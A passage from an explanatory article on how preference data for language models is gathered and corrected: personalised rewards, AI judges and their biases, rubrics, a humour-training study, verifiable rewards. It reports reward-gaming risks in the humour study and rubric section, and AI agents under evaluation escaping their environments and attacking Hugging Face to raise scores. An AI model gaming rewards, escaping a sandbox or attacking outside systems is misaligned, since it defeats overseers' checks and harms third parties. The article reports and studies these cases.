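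A further step is to predict how each person would rate a text. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) did this for potentially offensive text, and predicted individual ratings 22% better than a baseline and the variation among raters 33% better. Its model could use survey answers instead of tracking raters' identities. Race, opinions about toxic content online and social media use together worked about as well as full demographic details.

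The language model must then learn from these separate preferences without letting the largest group dominate. A common training method makes a reply more likely if it scores above the average. Suppose replies for one group score between 6 and 8, and replies for another score between 2 and 4. A reply that scores 4 would count as poor against the shared average of 5, although it is among the best for the second group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids this by comparing each reply only with others scored under the same preferences.

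Even methods designed for minorities can give less weight to their views. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for cultural minorities, but gives a minority's choice less weight the more strongly a global reward model prefers the other reply. The reasoning is that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake. That may be sensible when data are scarce and noisy, but it also limits what the method can learn from the questions on which the minority differs most.

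Predicting the preferences of individuals or groups requires some information about the raters, such as their identities or survey answers, and a personal reward also requires some information about the user. A chatbot without information about the user can offer several different answers, as in verbalized sampling, and let the user choose.

### AI judges

Replacing raters with an AI judge cuts the cost of a judgement from a dollar or more to less than a cent. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes several versions, such as asking an existing model to choose between replies or having the model in training judge its own. An AI judge can also give the same verdict every time it sees the same input, which removes much of the random error. But *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) points out that the trained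 model then inherits the judge's preferences instead of those of the people it will serve.

Song's survey covers three common biases in AI judges, which tend to favour longer replies, the reply shown first, and replies from their own family of models. Developers can correct for length, show each pair in both orders, and use judges from other model families. Combining several judges can average out their individual errors, but not a bias they all share.

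*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how much judges can differ on sensitive subjects. Three 7-billion-parameter models labelled tweets that people had already labelled. The people had labelled 43% of the tweets in one set as hateful and 67.5% of those in another as opposing abortion.

| Model | Hateful tweets it missed | Other tweets it called hateful | Tweets it labelled as opposing abortion |
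|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 28% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% | 44% |

Zephyr mislabelled many tweets in the first set, but its two kinds of error cancelled out, so it labelled exactly 43% of them as hateful. Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled far too many tweets as hateful, so a majority vote among the three models would probably have done so too. On abortion, all three understated the opposition. Kotte tried four sets of instructions, and none fixed the errors across all three models. Asking Mistral to consider safety and fairness lowered its figure for opposition from 44% to 37%.

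These are small, old models, and stronger ones match people better. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and their own 8-billion-parameter reward model on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences. GPT-4o scored 67.7%, and the reward model scored 70.6%. Human raters agree with one another only a little more often than that on typical comparisons. On jokes, where people agree less, the AI judge in the *HumorGen* study matched the volunteers' consensus on only 58% of pairs.

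The wording of the question also matters. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested small models as judges of short stories before and after each stage of training. As a basic check, they paired each story with its own words in random order. When they asked which story was *better*, every judge reliably chose the real one. When they asked which was *more creative*, both original models passed the check but every trained version failed, including one that chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

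Training also made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It did not clearly increase their preference for predictable writing, and the researchers put the largest plausible increase at about five percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability. For these two model families, the bigger risk is that the judge stops answering the question properly.

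### Choosing which comparisons people should judge

Developers can also save money by asking people only about the comparisons that matter most. Liu and colleagues looked for human-labelled pairs that their reward model predicted badly, then found similar pairs with unverified labels for AI judges to relabel. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. The AI judges saw related human-labelled examples before each choice.

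In a later stage, the researchers kept any pair whose existing label the reward model confidently agreed with, without checking it again. That makes a dataset of 26 million comparisons affordable, but it can also keep labels that reflect biases the reward model has already learned.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, search more actively for a reward model's mistakes. They train one language model to write a reply and a second to write an alternative, so that a group of reward models disagrees as much as possible about the pair. A developer could then send those pairs to human raters. In small experiments, the search found more pairs on which the group's average prediction was wrong. These experiments used an artificial judge instead of people, so the savings with real raters remain unknown. The search would also miss a bias that every reward model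 in the group had learned, because the models would agree.

### Rubrics and written principles

A rubric breaks one judgement into smaller questions. For a request to explain a medical test, the questions might be whether the reply covers what the test measures and its main risks, and whether it avoids jargon. An AI judge can check these points cheaply, and a developer can see why a reply scored badly.

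Rubrics work less well when a response can meet every criterion and still be poor. A joke can mention a dentist, contain a pun and end on a clear punchline without being funny. If the rubric gives a point for each, training will produce more jokes that meet the rubric, whether or not they are funny. A rubric can also reward a fault. In an earlier experiment, an AI model wrote a rule that rewarded replies for avoiding contentious corrections.

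Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model using general principles written in ordinary language. The model criticises and revises its replies according to these principles, and an AI judge uses such principles to produce preference labels. Outsiders can read and challenge a published principle, which they can't do with a bias hidden in thousands of ratings. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm. The few people who write the principles also have the influence that a rater pool would otherwise have, and if they are too similar, they can leave out as many people as a narrow pool would.

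### A model audience for humour

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to train a model to be funny in ordinary conversation without human raters. The model chatted about everyday office tasks with another AI model, which sometimes joked, teased or complained. After each reply, a third model, acting as the audience, estimated how likely the next response was to begin with laughter, and that estimate became part of the reward. The reward also included terms for staying on topic and not repeating itself.

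Larson also tested whether the audience's score could be gamed, and revised it before the last of three training runs. Superficial cues from either the model or its conversation partner raised the predicted amusement even when the reply was no funnier. Larson blocked the known cues, but some variants still worked. An alternative reward based on surprise failed completely, because it accepted incoherent text about as often as witty text. A filter for incoherence also rejected some witty replies. There was no sign that the trained model had learned to exploit these weaknesses, but a model trained for longer might.

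In the final test of 1,000 conversations, the combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. The humour part of the score rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeats with new conversations also missed the target, one narrowly, at 0.0148. In an earlier run, doubling the weight on humour had produced no clear improvement.

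The model therefore improved mainly on the parts of the task that were easy to score. Its humour score rose slightly, but this shows only that the AI audience predicted slightly more laughter, because nobody asked people whether the model had become funnier.

### What automatic checks can judge

Verifiable rewards avoid most of these problems when a task has a checkable answer. A unit test gives the same program the same result every time, and a more persuasive explanation can't change the result. There is no rater to get tired, miss a mistake or prefer a familiar style.

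An automatic check can still be incomplete. A program may pass every test but fail on a case the tests don't cover, and optimisation can favour such programs. Formenti and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environments. To get a higher score, they attacked the AI company Hugging Face and compromised part of its systems. Although this happened during an evaluation, training on a flawed check can reward the same kind of behaviour.

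Automated checks can't judge taste because the answer depends on the reader. Software can confirm that a joke mentions a dentist, but not that it is funny. Measuring an audience's laughter would be another form of human feedback, and the result would still depend on who was in the audience. Tone also depends on the reader, since a brisk reply might comfort one person who has just lost a parent and hurt another.

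Many questions about harm also have no reference answer. A check can confirm that a drug dose exceeds a published limit, but whether a chatbot should discuss the dose depends on who might be asking and how much risk is acceptable in return for useful information. Developers can turn their own answer into a rule and check compliance automatically, which makes enforcement consistent but doesn't settle whether the rule is right.

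### Which remedy treats which fault

The table also includes BA-DPO, the method that adjusts for how much each rater favours a named cue such as length.

| Remedy | Random error | Real differences | Shared bias | Missing people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer criteria | Reduces misreadings | Can suppress them | Helps only if the criteria address the bias | No effect | Small increase |
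| Tie option | Reduces forced guesses | Separates indifference from division | No effect | No effect | Little change |
| Repeated items | Measures it | Helps to identify them | No effect | No effect | Increase |
| Wider recruitment | Averages out individual quirks | Brings in more of them | Helps only if the new raters don't share it | Treats it directly | Increase |
| Reliability weights | Reduce it | Can silence a minority | Can strengthen it | No effect | Little change |
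| BA-DPO | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces a bias the developer can name | No effect | Needs rater records |
| Several reward experts | Reduce its effect in robot tests | Capture some, but not who holds them | No effect | No effect | Little change |
| Distributional, group-aware and personal rewards | Don't separate it without repeats | Preserve them | No effect | Help only if the data include them | Need more data |
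| AI feedback | Removes much of it | Often replaces them with one taste | Adds the judge's own biases | No effect | Large saving |
| Targeted human checks | Correct some mistakes | Little effect | Can miss it | No effect | Saving |
| Rubrics and written principles | Reduce it | Depend on the authors | Can remove or add it | Depend on the authors | Saving with an AI judge |
| Verifiable rewards | Remove rater error | Can't judge taste | Remove rater bias, but the check may have flaws | Not relevant if there is one right answer | Large saving |
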